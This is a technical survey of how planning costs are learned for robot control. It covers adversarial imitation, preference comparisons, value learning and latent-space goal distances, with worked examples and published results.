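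A neural network can replace the weighted sum, and the gradient of its output then replaces the features. Training lowers the cost along the expert's trajectories and raises it along the planner's. It can therefore remove a false minimum that a planner might exploit only if the planner used in training reaches it. On the line, a planner that plans three steps ahead goes to the false minimum at $x=3$, and training raises the cost there. A one-step planner never goes there, so the false minimum remains.

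### Planning while the cost is still changing

The sum over all trajectories is too large to compute for most systems, so researchers usually train a policy against the current cost, use its behaviour to estimate the planner's term, adjust the cost and repeat. Many then give the finished cost to a model predictive controller, which may visit quite different states from the policy. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominant approach for high-dimensional continuous control. The paper's method, MPAIL, instead uses an MPPI planner to produce the behaviour from the start.

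MPAIL trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the planner's. Write $D(x,x')$ for the probability it gives that a step from $x$ to $x'$ came from the expert. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the MPPI planner with the current cost and record its steps.
2. Train the discriminator on those steps and the expert's.
3. Set the stage cost to $\log(1-D) - \log D$, which is low for steps that look like the expert's.
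4. Update the value function that serves as the terminal cost.

Learning the cost requires only the expert's states, not its actions. With a perfect discriminator, the stage cost of a step equals $\log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$, where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the frequencies of that step in the planner's and the expert's behaviour. A step that makes up 3% of the expert's behaviour and 1% of the planner's has a cost of $-1.1$. If the planner copied the expert perfectly, every step they take would have a cost of zero. The cost therefore describes how the expert differs from the current planner, and may be of little use for a different planner.

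In simulation, Han and colleagues gave MPAIL four demonstrations of a car driving to a goal about 14 metres away, then started the car anywhere in a 40-metre square. MPAIL succeeded from many more of these starts than GAIL, an earlier method that trains a policy against a discriminator, and learned the task in less than half as many interactions. The planner planned at most 3 metres ahead, so the learned terminal cost had to guide the car towards the goal.

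The team's other main test used a small real car and a single demonstration lap, about 12 seconds of positions and speeds. They trained in simulation and then ran the result on the car. Over each method's best five laps, MPAIL strayed an average of 0.17 metres from the expert's path, GAIL's policy 0.56 metres, and an MPPI planner using the cost GAIL had learned 0.37 metres. MPAIL was also the fastest of the three, at 0.7 metres per second compared with the expert's 1.0.

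This supports training the cost with the planner that will use it, but the methods compared also differed in other ways. GAIL's cost used a different formula, $-\log D$, and its value function was learned from a policy that often drove in circles. When the team added that value function to the MPPI planner, the car often drove in circles too. MPAIL's advantage was also smaller on other tasks. It did about as well as the other methods at balancing a pole on a cart, and it struggled to compete with GAIL on a simulated four-legged robot.

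Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, apply the idea to robot arms that learn from camera images. Their system, MPAIL2, looks for the reward $r$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[r] - \beta\,\text{GP}(r),$$

where the last term penalises rewards that change too steeply. The difference between expert and learner is the same as in the maximum-entropy gradient. But the robot's average covers everything it has done since training began, where MPAIL used only recent behaviour. The paper gives two reasons: a reward trained only on recent behaviour can converge to a meaningless constant, and a sampling planner has to score many states unlike those the robot has visited.

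In under 40 minutes, MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place an object without rewards or a record of the demonstrator's actions. It succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 16% for a version that acted through its policy without planning and 12% for a network trained to copy the demonstrator's actions. These figures are for the best saved version from each run, which the team chose afterwards by testing. The last version of MPAIL2 succeeded in 68% of trials. On a block-pushing task, MPAIL2's success rate fell from 100% for the best version to 62% for the last, below the copying network's 94%. Without a reliable rule for when to stop training, the last version's results better indicate what a user would get.

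Planning helped most early on, while the reward was still changing, when the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy. Once the reward stopped changing, the policy did better than the planner, because the planner averaged its sampled plans and the average drifted away from the best one.

### Preferences

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Comparisons only require someone who can recognise which of two attempts is better. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two learned costs into the probability that a person prefers trajectory $A$ to trajectory $B$:

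$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat{C}(A)-\hat{C}(B)\big)}.$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ of the choices people made. Suppose $A$ ends at $x=1.5$ and $B$ at $x=0$, and the network currently gives them costs of 2 and 1. A person prefers $A$, which is closer to the goal. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. The derivative of the loss is 0.73 with respect to $\hat{C}(A)$ and $-0.73$ with respect to $\hat{C}(B)$. If the two costs could move freely, a gradient descent step of size 1 would change them to 1.27 and 1.73, raising the probability to 0.61 and lowering the loss to 0.49.

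The two costs still add up to 3, because a comparison gives information only about their difference. If no compared trajectory goes beyond $x=2$, no term in the loss depends directly on the cost there, and that cost changes only as a side effect of fitting the network elsewhere.

In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) use this loss to fit the objective of a model predictive controller. They simulate three masses joined by springs, which the controller must bring to rest by pushing on the outer two. Despite the title, programmed rules rather than people choose between trajectories. One rule picks the trajectory with the lower hidden quadratic cost. The other picks the one that settles sooner, and breaks ties in favour of gentler pushing.

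The team generated 50 trajectories with randomly tuned linear-quadratic regulators, labelled pairs of them, and fitted a quadratic objective 20 times from different starting guesses. They kept the fit that best predicted the labels of 500 held-out pairs and used it to control the masses from 200 random starts. In the table, a cost of 1 is the controller's average cost with the hidden weights.

| Labelled pairs | Hidden-cost rule: held-out accuracy | Hidden-cost rule: cost achieved | Settling rule: held-out accuracy | Settling rule: median steps to settle |
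|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 | 83.2% | 10 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 | 90.6% | 16 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 | not reported | not reported |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 | 93.6% | 9 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 94.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 | 94.2% | 8 |

The method works well with enough labels, particularly when a quadratic objective can represent the rule exactly. But accuracy in predicting choices is a poor indicator of how well an objective controls the masses, at least with few labels. On the settling rule, the objective fitted to 20 pairs predicted choices better than random weights did but controlled the masses worse, and from at least one start the masses had not settled after 30 steps. On the hidden-cost rule, the fits to 60 and 100 pairs differ by one correct answer in 500, but the more accurate fit led to an 11% higher cost.

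Random weights predict 83% of the choices, which is also odd. The two trajectories in a pair mostly start from different states, so the one that starts nearer to rest probably wins under almost any sensible weights. Such pairs are easy to predict but give little information about which controller is better.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods for reducing the number of labels needed, both comparing only trajectories that share a starting state. The first picks pairs from a fixed pool, favouring those that have $P$ close to 0.5 and differ from the pairs already labelled. The two trajectories in a pair must also differ from each other, since the preference between nearly identical trajectories always looks uncertain. The second picks a new starting state and runs the current learned controller and a randomly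 chosen alternative from it. A label then records which did better.

With 40 labelled pairs, the pool method settled the masses in 8.5 steps on average and the second method in 9.6, compared with 8.9 for an objective fitted to 300 pairs. A programmed rule again supplied the labels. A real person would have to make more than 40 judgements, because after each new label the team fitted the objective twice and kept the version that did better in simulated tests, and the person would have to make that choice too.

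In the second method, the judge evaluates the controller's own trajectories. In the line example, a judge would reject the three-step planner's run to $x=3$, and training would raise the cost there. We can't tell from the spring experiments how well this works, because their objectives are bowl-shaped, with a single minimum at the right place. A neural network cost isn't restricted to that shape, and Bakshi and Bose's experiments measure what happens when a planner searches harder against costs learned from preferences.

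### Experience

The system can learn a terminal cost from its own operation by temporal-difference learning, which compares the estimate at one state with the estimate at the next. After the system takes action $u$ in state $x$ and arrives at $x'$, the target for $V(x)$ and the update are

$$y = \ell(x,u) + \gamma\,\bar{V}(x'), \qquad V(x) \leftarrow V(x) + \alpha\,\big[y - V(x)\big].$$

The discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\bar{V}$ is a copy of $V$ that changes slowly, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

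Suppose the point on the line has a stage cost of $(x-1)^2$ and a discount of 0.9, and it moves from 0 to 0.5. The current estimates are $V(0)=1$ and $\bar{V}(0.5)=0.4$. The stage cost at $x=0$ is 1, so the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 1.36$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate at $x=0$ moves halfway to the target, from 1 to 1.18.

The target combines an observation with the network's estimate. If the true value at $x=0.5$ were 0.8, the estimate would be too low by 0.4 and the target by 0.36. So an error at one state spreads to the states that lead to it, shrinking by only 10% per step. A planner also tends to choose states whose predicted future cost is too low, and the length of its horizon affects how much this matters.

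MPAIL2 looks several steps ahead when it computes its targets. Written with costs, the recursion is

$$G_k = \ell_k + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,\bar{V}(x_{k+1}) + \lambda\,G_{k+1}\big].$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the one-step target. With $\lambda=1$ it is the sum of the costs along the predicted steps, with the value estimate used only at the end. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ blend the two. Longer sums carry a change in the reward to distant states sooner, which is useful when the reward itself is being learned. They also bring in errors from the dynamics model, and Han and colleagues find that MPAIL2's predicted rewards get worse the further ahead it predicts. The value function can't correct errors in the learned reward, because its training targets are computed from that reward.

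A value function also depends on behaviour. It estimates the future cost if the system keeps acting in a particular way, and a planner may act differently. That may be why GAIL's value function made the small car circle. MPAIL learned its value function from the planner's own driving, and this value function helped. Without it, simulated cars that started facing the wrong way often drove at random and never returned to the expert's route. Training with the value function but no learned stage cost was unstable. Even a well-trained value function extrapolates in states that the system has never entered.

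### Why many costs fit the same data

More data of the same kind may not settle which cost is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what remains undetermined with unlimited data. One important case is potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and define a new stage cost

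$$\ell'(x,u,x') = \ell(x,u,x') + \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x).$$

Over a plan of $H$ steps, the added terms cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\ell'_k = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\ell_k + \gamma^H\Phi(x_H) - \Phi(x_0).$$

The last term is the same for every plan from $x_0$. If $\Phi$ is bounded, the term before it vanishes as $H$ grows. An expert who plans for the whole future therefore behaves identically under both costs, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two costs.

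A planner with a short horizon can behave very differently if $\gamma\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$ is added to its stage cost, where $\gamma$ is the discount and $x'$ is the next state. For example, a point on a line might have the stage cost $(x'-1)^2$, with $\Phi(x)=-10x$ over a long but finite stretch. With $\gamma=0.9$, a one-step planner with no terminal cost then minimises $(x'-1)^2-9x'$, so it leaves the goal at $x=1$ and continues to $x=5.5$. Subtracting $\Phi$ from the terminal cost would cancel the effect exactly. A stage cost learned from demonstrations may therefore be usable only with a terminal cost that matches it.

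The remaining ambiguity depends on how the expert behaves. An expert who sometimes makes mistakes reveals how bad those mistakes are, so unlimited demonstrations determine the cost of everything reachable, up to potential shaping and one further change that matters when outcomes are random. An expert who never makes mistakes reveals much less, because the cost of states the expert never visits can be almost anything, as long as it does not make going there look worthwhile.

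Noise in comparisons is informative for the same reason. If a person picks $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and over $C$ 95% of the time, the model's estimated gap between $A$ and $C$ is about three times the gap between $A$ and $B$. If the person always made the same choices, the comparisons would reveal only the order. These results assume that people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which Skalse and colleagues do not expect to hold exactly.

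When outcomes are random, the cost can also change without affecting the expert's behaviour. Suppose an action leads to state $E$ or state $F$ with equal probability. Raising the cost of reaching $E$ by 1 and lowering the cost of reaching $F$ by 1 leaves the action's average cost unchanged, so the expert behaves the same way. If the same action on the real robot always leads to $F$, the learned cost is wrong by 1. The paper proves more generally that when the dynamics change, a cost that fits the demonstrations perfectly can take any average value on the affected actions. This is a risk for any cost learned in a simulator and used on a physical machine.

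Limited data can also leave the cost ambiguous when two features always occur together. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so "run right" and "get the coin" fit the data equally well. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, inconsistent choices and partly hidden states all make such mistakes worse in costs learned from preferences. Optimising the mistaken rewards led the system away from the training data, to behaviour with high learned reward but low true reward.

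### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data and so have the same gaps. A test on held-out data therefore misses the false minimum on the line. In the spring experiments, the held-out trajectories came from randomly tuned regulators, but the learned objective was used to rank the candidate plans of a controller that was minimising it.

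Even when the data has no gaps, an average over a test set gives little weight to rare errors, which a search is good at finding. A perfect score on 500 independent test pairs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.6%. If the learned cost were far too low for 0.6% of a planner's candidate plans, a set of 256 candidates would contain at least one such plan 79% of the time. Random shooting would pick that plan whenever its predicted cost was lower than those of the good plans.

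A more relevant test is to run the planner, show its trajectories to someone who can judge them, and compare the judgements with the predicted costs. Those trajectories can then become training data, as in MPAIL and in the second method of El Hasnaouy and colleagues. But each round corrects the cost only in states the current planner reaches. After training has raised the cost at $x=3$, the lowest learned cost may lie at $x=4$, where a planner with a longer horizon would find it.

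## Is distance to a goal image a good planning cost?

A planner that works from camera images doesn't need demonstrations or preferences if it has a picture of the finished task, because it can look for actions whose predicted outcome resembles the picture. Comparing the images pixel by pixel works badly because large objects, such as the robot's own arm, dominate the difference (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*). These planners therefore compare latent states, the vectors that a neural network called an encoder computes from the images.

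One round of planning goes as follows:

1. Encode the current camera image as $z_0$ and the goal image as $z_g$.
2. Draw candidate action sequences.
3. For each candidate $a$, start from $z_0$ and apply a learned dynamics model, called the predictor, $H$ times to get a predicted latent state $\hat{z}_H$.
4. Score the candidate by the distance from $\hat{z}_H$ to $z_g$, and improve the candidates with a search such as CEM.
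5. Execute the first action, take a new picture and start again.

The stage cost is zero and the distance is the terminal cost, as for the point on the line.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC plans this way on real robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. The predictor's training data included the position of the robot's hand, but not which task the robot was doing or whether it succeeded.

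The encoder turns an image into 256 patches of 1,408 numbers each, and the planner minimises

$$\hat{C}(a) = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|_1,$$

the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. An action is a change in the hand's position, orientation and grip. The team limited each action to about 13 cm of travel, because the predictor had seen few larger moves.

They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with 10 trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy they trained to copy recorded behaviour towards a goal image.

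| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

In the team's timing comparison, each action took 16 seconds to plan on one graphics card, with 10 rounds of 800 samples and a one-step horizon. Planning with Cosmos, a video generation model, took 4 minutes per action with a tenth of the samples, and never completed a pick-and-place trial.

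With a one-step horizon, the planner picks whichever action brings the next image closest to the goal image. This works for moving the hand to a position, where it came within 4 cm of the target, but not for moving a cup across a table, because the hand must first go to the cup, which may be far from where the hand appears in the goal image. Assran and colleagues therefore manually divided pick-and-place into stages short enough for the distance to be a useful guide. They gave the planner three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place, and the planner worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively.

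Pick-and-place succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so some of the difference may be chance. The setup was also sensitive to camera position, and the team had to try several positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

### Larger predictors

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept the L1 distance and used a newer version of the frozen encoder. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner gets only one goal image, which shows the final state.

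They measured how far the predicted latent states were from the real ones over nine steps. This error falls with training compute $C$ along a smooth curve,

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma\ln C},$$

where the other letters are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001. The constant $E$, the error left over with unlimited compute, is about 0.2 on real robot data. The largest models are already close to it, so Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend on more varied data as well as on size.

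Planning also improved with more training. In simulated kitchens, models needed about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training before they could move the hand to a target, and three times as many before they could do so while holding an object. Getting around an obstacle took between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$. Pushing an object towards a target, a task in which any movement in the right direction counted as success, took about $10^{22}$.

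Increasing model size alone did not solve the obstacle task. When trained on two-step predictions, a 300-million-parameter model reached a higher final reward than a 1-billion-parameter one. Results improved reliably with compute only after the team trained on ten-step predictions and added sharper images. This makes sense because, under this cost, a plan that stops halfway round an obstacle may score worse than staying put. The planner therefore has to predict far enough ahead to include the hand's arrival on the other side.

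On a real arm, the 8-billion model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The 4-billion model's rates were 60%, 30% and 21%. The pick-and-place figures are well below V-JEPA 2-AC's, but V-JEPA 2-AC used three pictures and the setups differ in other ways. Recording even the single picture took some work, because the team placed the object in the gripper by hand and ran the robot through a preset motion.

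This scaling applied only to the predictor. The encoder was the same at every size, so the distance between two given images also stayed the same.

### Why this is a learned cost

The L1 formula has no parameters to fit, but the encoder inside it has a billion. These were trained by having the network predict the latent states of hidden parts of videos. That training favours features that help with prediction, but it doesn't require the distance between two images to match the effort of getting from one to the other.

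If the designer's true cost is the number of steps left to reach the goal, the latent distance is a learned approximation of it. Even when the predictor forecasts a state correctly, the encoder may place that state too near the goal or too far from it. The distance is guaranteed to be correct only at the goal, where it is zero, but it is also zero for any other state that the encoder maps to the same vector.

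### When a small distance is not progress

Much of the evidence on this question comes from LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder and predictor together, from scratch, on images of the task. The encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and the CEM planner minimises the squared Euclidean distance to the goal image's numbers.

#### Obstacles

In the simulated task TwoRoom, a dot has to pass through a doorway into the next room. In tests by You and colleagues, LeWorldModel succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. The dot got stuck far from the goal in every failed run they examined.

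To find out why, they placed the dot at every permitted position and computed its latent distance to the goal. In one example, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the length of the shortest route for positions within 12 pixels of the goal. Over the whole map the correlation was $-0.17$, slightly worse than a random ranking. The distance had false minima like the one at $x=3$ on the line, but at ordinary positions inside the rooms.

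Replacing the predictor with the simulator made every prediction correct, but success fell by a further 5 to 8 points, so prediction error did not cause the failures. Weak search did not cause them either, since using four times as many samples raised success by at most 3.2 points on any of four tasks.

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) reports the same failure with I-JEPA, a general-purpose image encoder not trained on the task. In a two-room world, the planner reached 21 of 25 goals in its starting room but only 6 of 25 in the other.

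#### Irrelevant visual detail

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, isolated the effect of visual appearance. They rendered the same recorded movements with one appearance or with many, varying features that do not affect the physics, and trained a plain LeWorldModel on each version. On Push-T, where a disk pushes a T-shaped block into position, success fell from 72.2% with one appearance to 9.1% with 24. On TwoRoom it fell from 88.5% to 53.2% with 36 appearances. Success hardly changed on Cube, a block-moving task, or Reacher, an arm-reaching task.

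The current and goal images shared an appearance in these tests, so a colour mismatch did not cause the planner's errors. Shi and colleagues point instead to information the encoder discards. Suppose the point on the line starts at $x=0$ and moves by $-1$ or $+1$, and the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state. The predictor can then forecast that state perfectly, with zero training loss, but the planner can't choose between the two moves because their outcomes are equally far from the goal in latent space.

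#### Scenes in which little moves

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, built a benchmark called SLIM, in which a small disk must push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel succeeded in 98% of their Push-T trials but in only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM. Random actions on SLIM changed 0.37% of the image per prediction step, compared with 0.64% on Push-T. Leaving the disk and the objects out of the latent states therefore added little to the prediction error, and the team could not recover the position of either from those states. The distance to the goal was nearly the same for every plan.

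Changing the simulation so that actions moved more of the image raised success from 0.5% to 53%. Doubling the radius of the objects made no difference, so their size in itself was not the problem.

### Putting the missing information back

These failures need different fixes. In TwoRoom, the latent states contain the dot's position, since You et al. recovered a good map of the rooms by looking only at which states were neighbours. On SLIM, the latent states lack the position, and no new distance formula can separate two outcomes that the encoder has merged.

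Shi and colleagues and Strohm and colleagues both add an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains a small network to work out the action from the latent states before and after it. In the example of the point, the two moves lead to the same latent state, so the best guess is 0 and the mean squared error is 1. More generally, if actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ occur with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and the encoder merges their outcomes, the error is at least

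$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d_a}\,\|a_1-a_2\|^2,$$

where $d_a$ is the number of values in an action. The encoder can lower this error only by keeping the outcomes apart. The small network plays no part in planning, so the planner itself doesn't change.

With this loss, success on Push-T with 24 appearances rose from 9.1% to 77.2%. This is higher than the plain model's success rate with one appearance, but lower than the 87.5% reached with this loss and one appearance. On TwoRoom with 36 appearances, success rose from 53.2% to 97.3%.

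On SLIM, Strohm and colleagues also applied the loss to predicted latent states, and average success rose from 0.3% to 35%. Most of the gain came from the easiest level, where the disk only has to move itself and success reached 99%. Success on the medium pushing level was 24%, hardly better than the 20% from always moving in one well-chosen direction. It was 16% on the hard level and zero on the hardest. The loss had no effect when the team shuffled the action labels, so the gain depended on the link between actions and their outcomes.

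#### Supervising what decides success

*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) starts from the rule that a benchmark uses to judge a trial. In the paper's block-stacking task, the robot's hand must end within 2 cm of its goal position. A linear readout of LeWorldModel's latent state located the hand with a median error of 3.2 cm, which is too coarse to tell success from failure. Hara and Suzuki added a training loss that makes the quantities in the success rule readable from both the encoder's output and the predictor's. The planner doesn't use the extra network added for this loss.

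Success rose from 91.5% to 95.0% on Push-T, from 68.5% to 71.9% on Cube, and from 30.1% to about 35% on stacking. Supervising everything in the rule made no significant difference on a coffee pod insertion task. Each test used 2,000 trials but only one training run per model, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary between training runs.

Making a quantity easier to read from the latent state does not always improve planning. Supervision reduced the error in the hand's position to 0.14 cm, yet supervising only the hand did not improve stacking. The planning cost still adds up differences across the whole latent state, and the hand may account for a small part of them. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, supervising only the object lowered stacking success by 7.7 points, while supervising both the hand and the object raised it by 4.2.

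### Measuring distance differently

#### Distances along the data

You et al. keep the trained model unchanged and replace the straight-line distance. They suggest that latent states lie near a curved surface, so two states can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like the two ends of a horseshoe.

The method encodes a sample of training images and builds a graph by linking any two that are among each other's nearest neighbours. To score a plan, it connects the predicted state and the goal to this graph and measures the shortest path between them. For states very close to the goal, it still uses the straight-line distance. Most of the computation happens before planning, so a search takes at most 7% longer.

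On TwoRoom, success at 75 steps rose from 27% to 95%. On Push-T it rose from 43% to 63% at 50 steps and from 13% to 28% at 100. The network also penalises predicted states far from the training data, which could have explained the gain by itself. But when the team kept that penalty and went back to straight lines between the points of the network, success on TwoRoom at 75 steps was only 41%, so most of the gain came from following the paths.

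Contact between objects remains a weakness. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it. Even with a perfect predictor, the method solved only 36% of Push-T trials at 100 steps. All the starts and goals came from recordings used to train the model.

#### A trained goal cost

Mylonas and Spyropoulos train a small network, called an adapter, that transforms the latent states just before the planner compares them. They rely on the raw distance being useful near the goal. The ball starts close to the goal at first, and the planner collects its own trajectories. For an earlier image $x_e$ and a later image $x_l$ from a successful run, the adapter minimises

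$$\max\{0,\; m + c(x_l) - c(x_e)\},$$

where $c$ is the adapted distance to the goal and $m$ is a margin. If the margin is 0.1 and the costs are 0.5 for the earlier image and 0.6 for the later one, the loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero once the later image is cheaper by 0.1. The next round starts the ball farther away and uses the improved cost. Failed runs contribute some comparisons too, based on how near they came to successful routes.

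In 50 test cases, success rose from 54% to 98% in the two-room world, DotWall, and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. When the wall and doorway were moved, the adapter still ranked pairs of positions correctly 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the raw distance, but the experiments did not test planning there.

The method requires a way to tell when a run has succeeded, and starting points all around the goal. The two-room world took 6,121 runs, even though the ball's state is just two coordinates. The state of a robot arm among loose objects has many more coordinates, so covering its possible starting states could take a very large number of runs.

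#### Distances that approximate a value function

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, train the encoder so that latent distance approximates the discounted number of steps to the goal. Let $d(x,g)$ be the distance from state $x$ to goal $g$. For a recorded step from $x$ to $x'$, training compares $d(x,g)$ with the temporal-difference target

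$$1 + \gamma\,d(x',g).$$

The loss penalises predicted distances above the target much more than those below it, so short routes in the data count for more than detours. Suppose recorded steps from one state give targets of 5 and 15 equally often. Minimising an ordinary squared loss would give a prediction of 10. Weighting the squared errors by 0.9 when the prediction is too high and 0.1 when it is too low gives 6.

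The best version also allows the distance from $A$ to $B$ to differ from the distance from $B$ to $A$. Compared with an encoder trained only to predict and to keep latent states varied, it raised success from 55% to 71% in a two-room world with small steps, from 89% to 96% with larger steps, and from 54% to 63% in mazes. The maze figures come from 80 trials, so the difference there is about seven mazes. With a symmetric distance, maze success was 49%, lower than without the method.

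Destrade and colleagues expect the learned distance to be least accurate far from the goal, partly because of the discount. With $\gamma=0.95$, the last step before the goal adds 1 to the distance, but the fiftieth-to-last adds only 0.08. At that range, small errors in the network's output can make it hard to tell which of two states is closer to the goal.

### Which results can be compared

Three of the teams tested their repairs on LeWorldModel, using several of the same tasks. The table shows success before and after each repair. These results are for one visual appearance and, for You and colleagues, goals 25 steps away.

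| Task | You and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Hara and Suzuki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 91% → 91% | 72% → 88% | 92% → 95% |
| Cube | 48% → 58% | 61% → 71% | 69% → 72% |
| Reacher | 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 85% → 83% |
| TwoRoom | 91% → 100% | 89% → 91% | not tested |

The same unrepaired model scores from 48% to 69% on Cube and from 72% to 92% on Push-T, where Strohm and colleagues report 98%. Those gaps are larger than most of the gains, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. The table also understates the benefit of the path-based distance, which helps most when goals are farther away.

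The adapter and the value-shaped encoder share no benchmark with each other or with these studies. DotWall, TwoRoom and the world used by Destrade and colleagues are all two rooms joined by a doorway, but the experiments in them used different encoders. Destrade and colleagues also moved the wall and doorway between trials and searched with MPPI instead of CEM. Given these differences, the adapter's larger gain is no reason to prefer it.

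## How can a cost be trained through the planner that will use it?

Most of the methods described so far fit a cost to data and then give it to a planner, but a cost that fits the data well can still lead to poor control. MPAIL trains the cost on the planner's own behaviour, but it doesn't calculate how a change in the cost would change the plan. Engineers who can calculate this can adjust the cost by gradient descent until the planner's actions match the ones they want.

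### How the best plan moves

Suppose a planner makes a single move $u$ from position $x$ towards a goal $g$, and minimises

$$\tfrac12 q\,(x+u-g)^2 + \tfrac12 r\,u^2.$$

The weight $q$ penalises missing the goal and $r$ penalises effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u^\ast = \frac{q\,(g-x)}{q+r}, \qquad \frac{du^\ast}{dq} = \frac{r\,(g-x)}{(q+r)^2}.$$

With $x=0$ and $g=q=r=1$, the planner moves by 0.5, and the derivative of $u^\ast$ with respect to $q$ is 0.25. If an expert in the same position moves by 0.8, the loss $\frac12(u^\ast-0.8)^2$ has gradient $(0.5-0.8)\times 0.25 = -0.075$ with respect to $q$. Gradient descent therefore raises $q$ until it reaches 4, where the planner also moves by 0.8.

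The expert's action determines only the ratio $q/r$. If training adjusts both weights in small steps from $q=r=1$, it ends near $q=1.37$ and $r=0.34$, which reproduce the expert's action exactly as well as $q=4$ and $r=1$ do.

Most planners have no such formula for $u^\ast$, but the derivative follows from the condition that defines the best plan. Let $\hat{C}(a,\theta)$ be the learned cost of plan $a$ with parameters $\theta$. Without constraints, the slope is zero at the best plan, so $\nabla_a\hat{C}(a^\ast(\theta),\theta)=0$. This holds for every $\theta$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\theta$ is zero too:

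$$\nabla^2_{aa}\hat{C}\;\frac{da^\ast}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{a\theta}\hat{C} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da^\ast}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{aa}\hat{C}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{a\theta}\hat{C}.$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{aa}\hat{C}$ gives the curvature of the cost in the actions, and the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{a\theta}\hat{C}$ measures how the cost's slope in the actions changes with the parameters. In the example, the Hessian is $q+r=2$ and the mixed derivative is $x+u^\ast-g=-0.5$, which again gives $-(-0.5)/2=0.25$. This method is implicit differentiation. It fails where the Hessian has no inverse, as with a piecewise-linear cost.

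The derivative describes only small movements of the plan. For example, the three-step planner on the line goes to the false minimum at $x=3$. If one parameter raises or lowers the learned cost everywhere beyond $x=2$, raising that cost by slightly more than 1 would send the planner to the goal. Smaller increases don't move the plan, so the derivative is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the parameter. Maximum-entropy training would still raise the cost there, because it doesn't differentiate the plan.

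### When the plan sits on a limit

If the actions have limits, the slope of the cost need not be zero at the best plan. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions replace that requirement. Call a constraint active if the best plan lies exactly on it, and write the active constraints as $Ga=b$. At the optimum,

$$\nabla_a\hat{C} + G^\top\nu = 0, \qquad Ga^\ast = b,$$

where the multipliers $\nu$ measure how strongly the cost pushes against each limit. Differentiating both equations gives

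$$\begin{bmatrix}\nabla^2_{aa}\hat{C} & G^\top\\ G & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}da^\ast/d\theta\\ d\nu/d\theta\end{bmatrix} = -\begin{bmatrix}\nabla^2_{a\theta}\hat{C}\\ 0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The bottom row requires $G\,da^\ast/d\theta=0$, so the plan can slide along an active limit but can't leave it.

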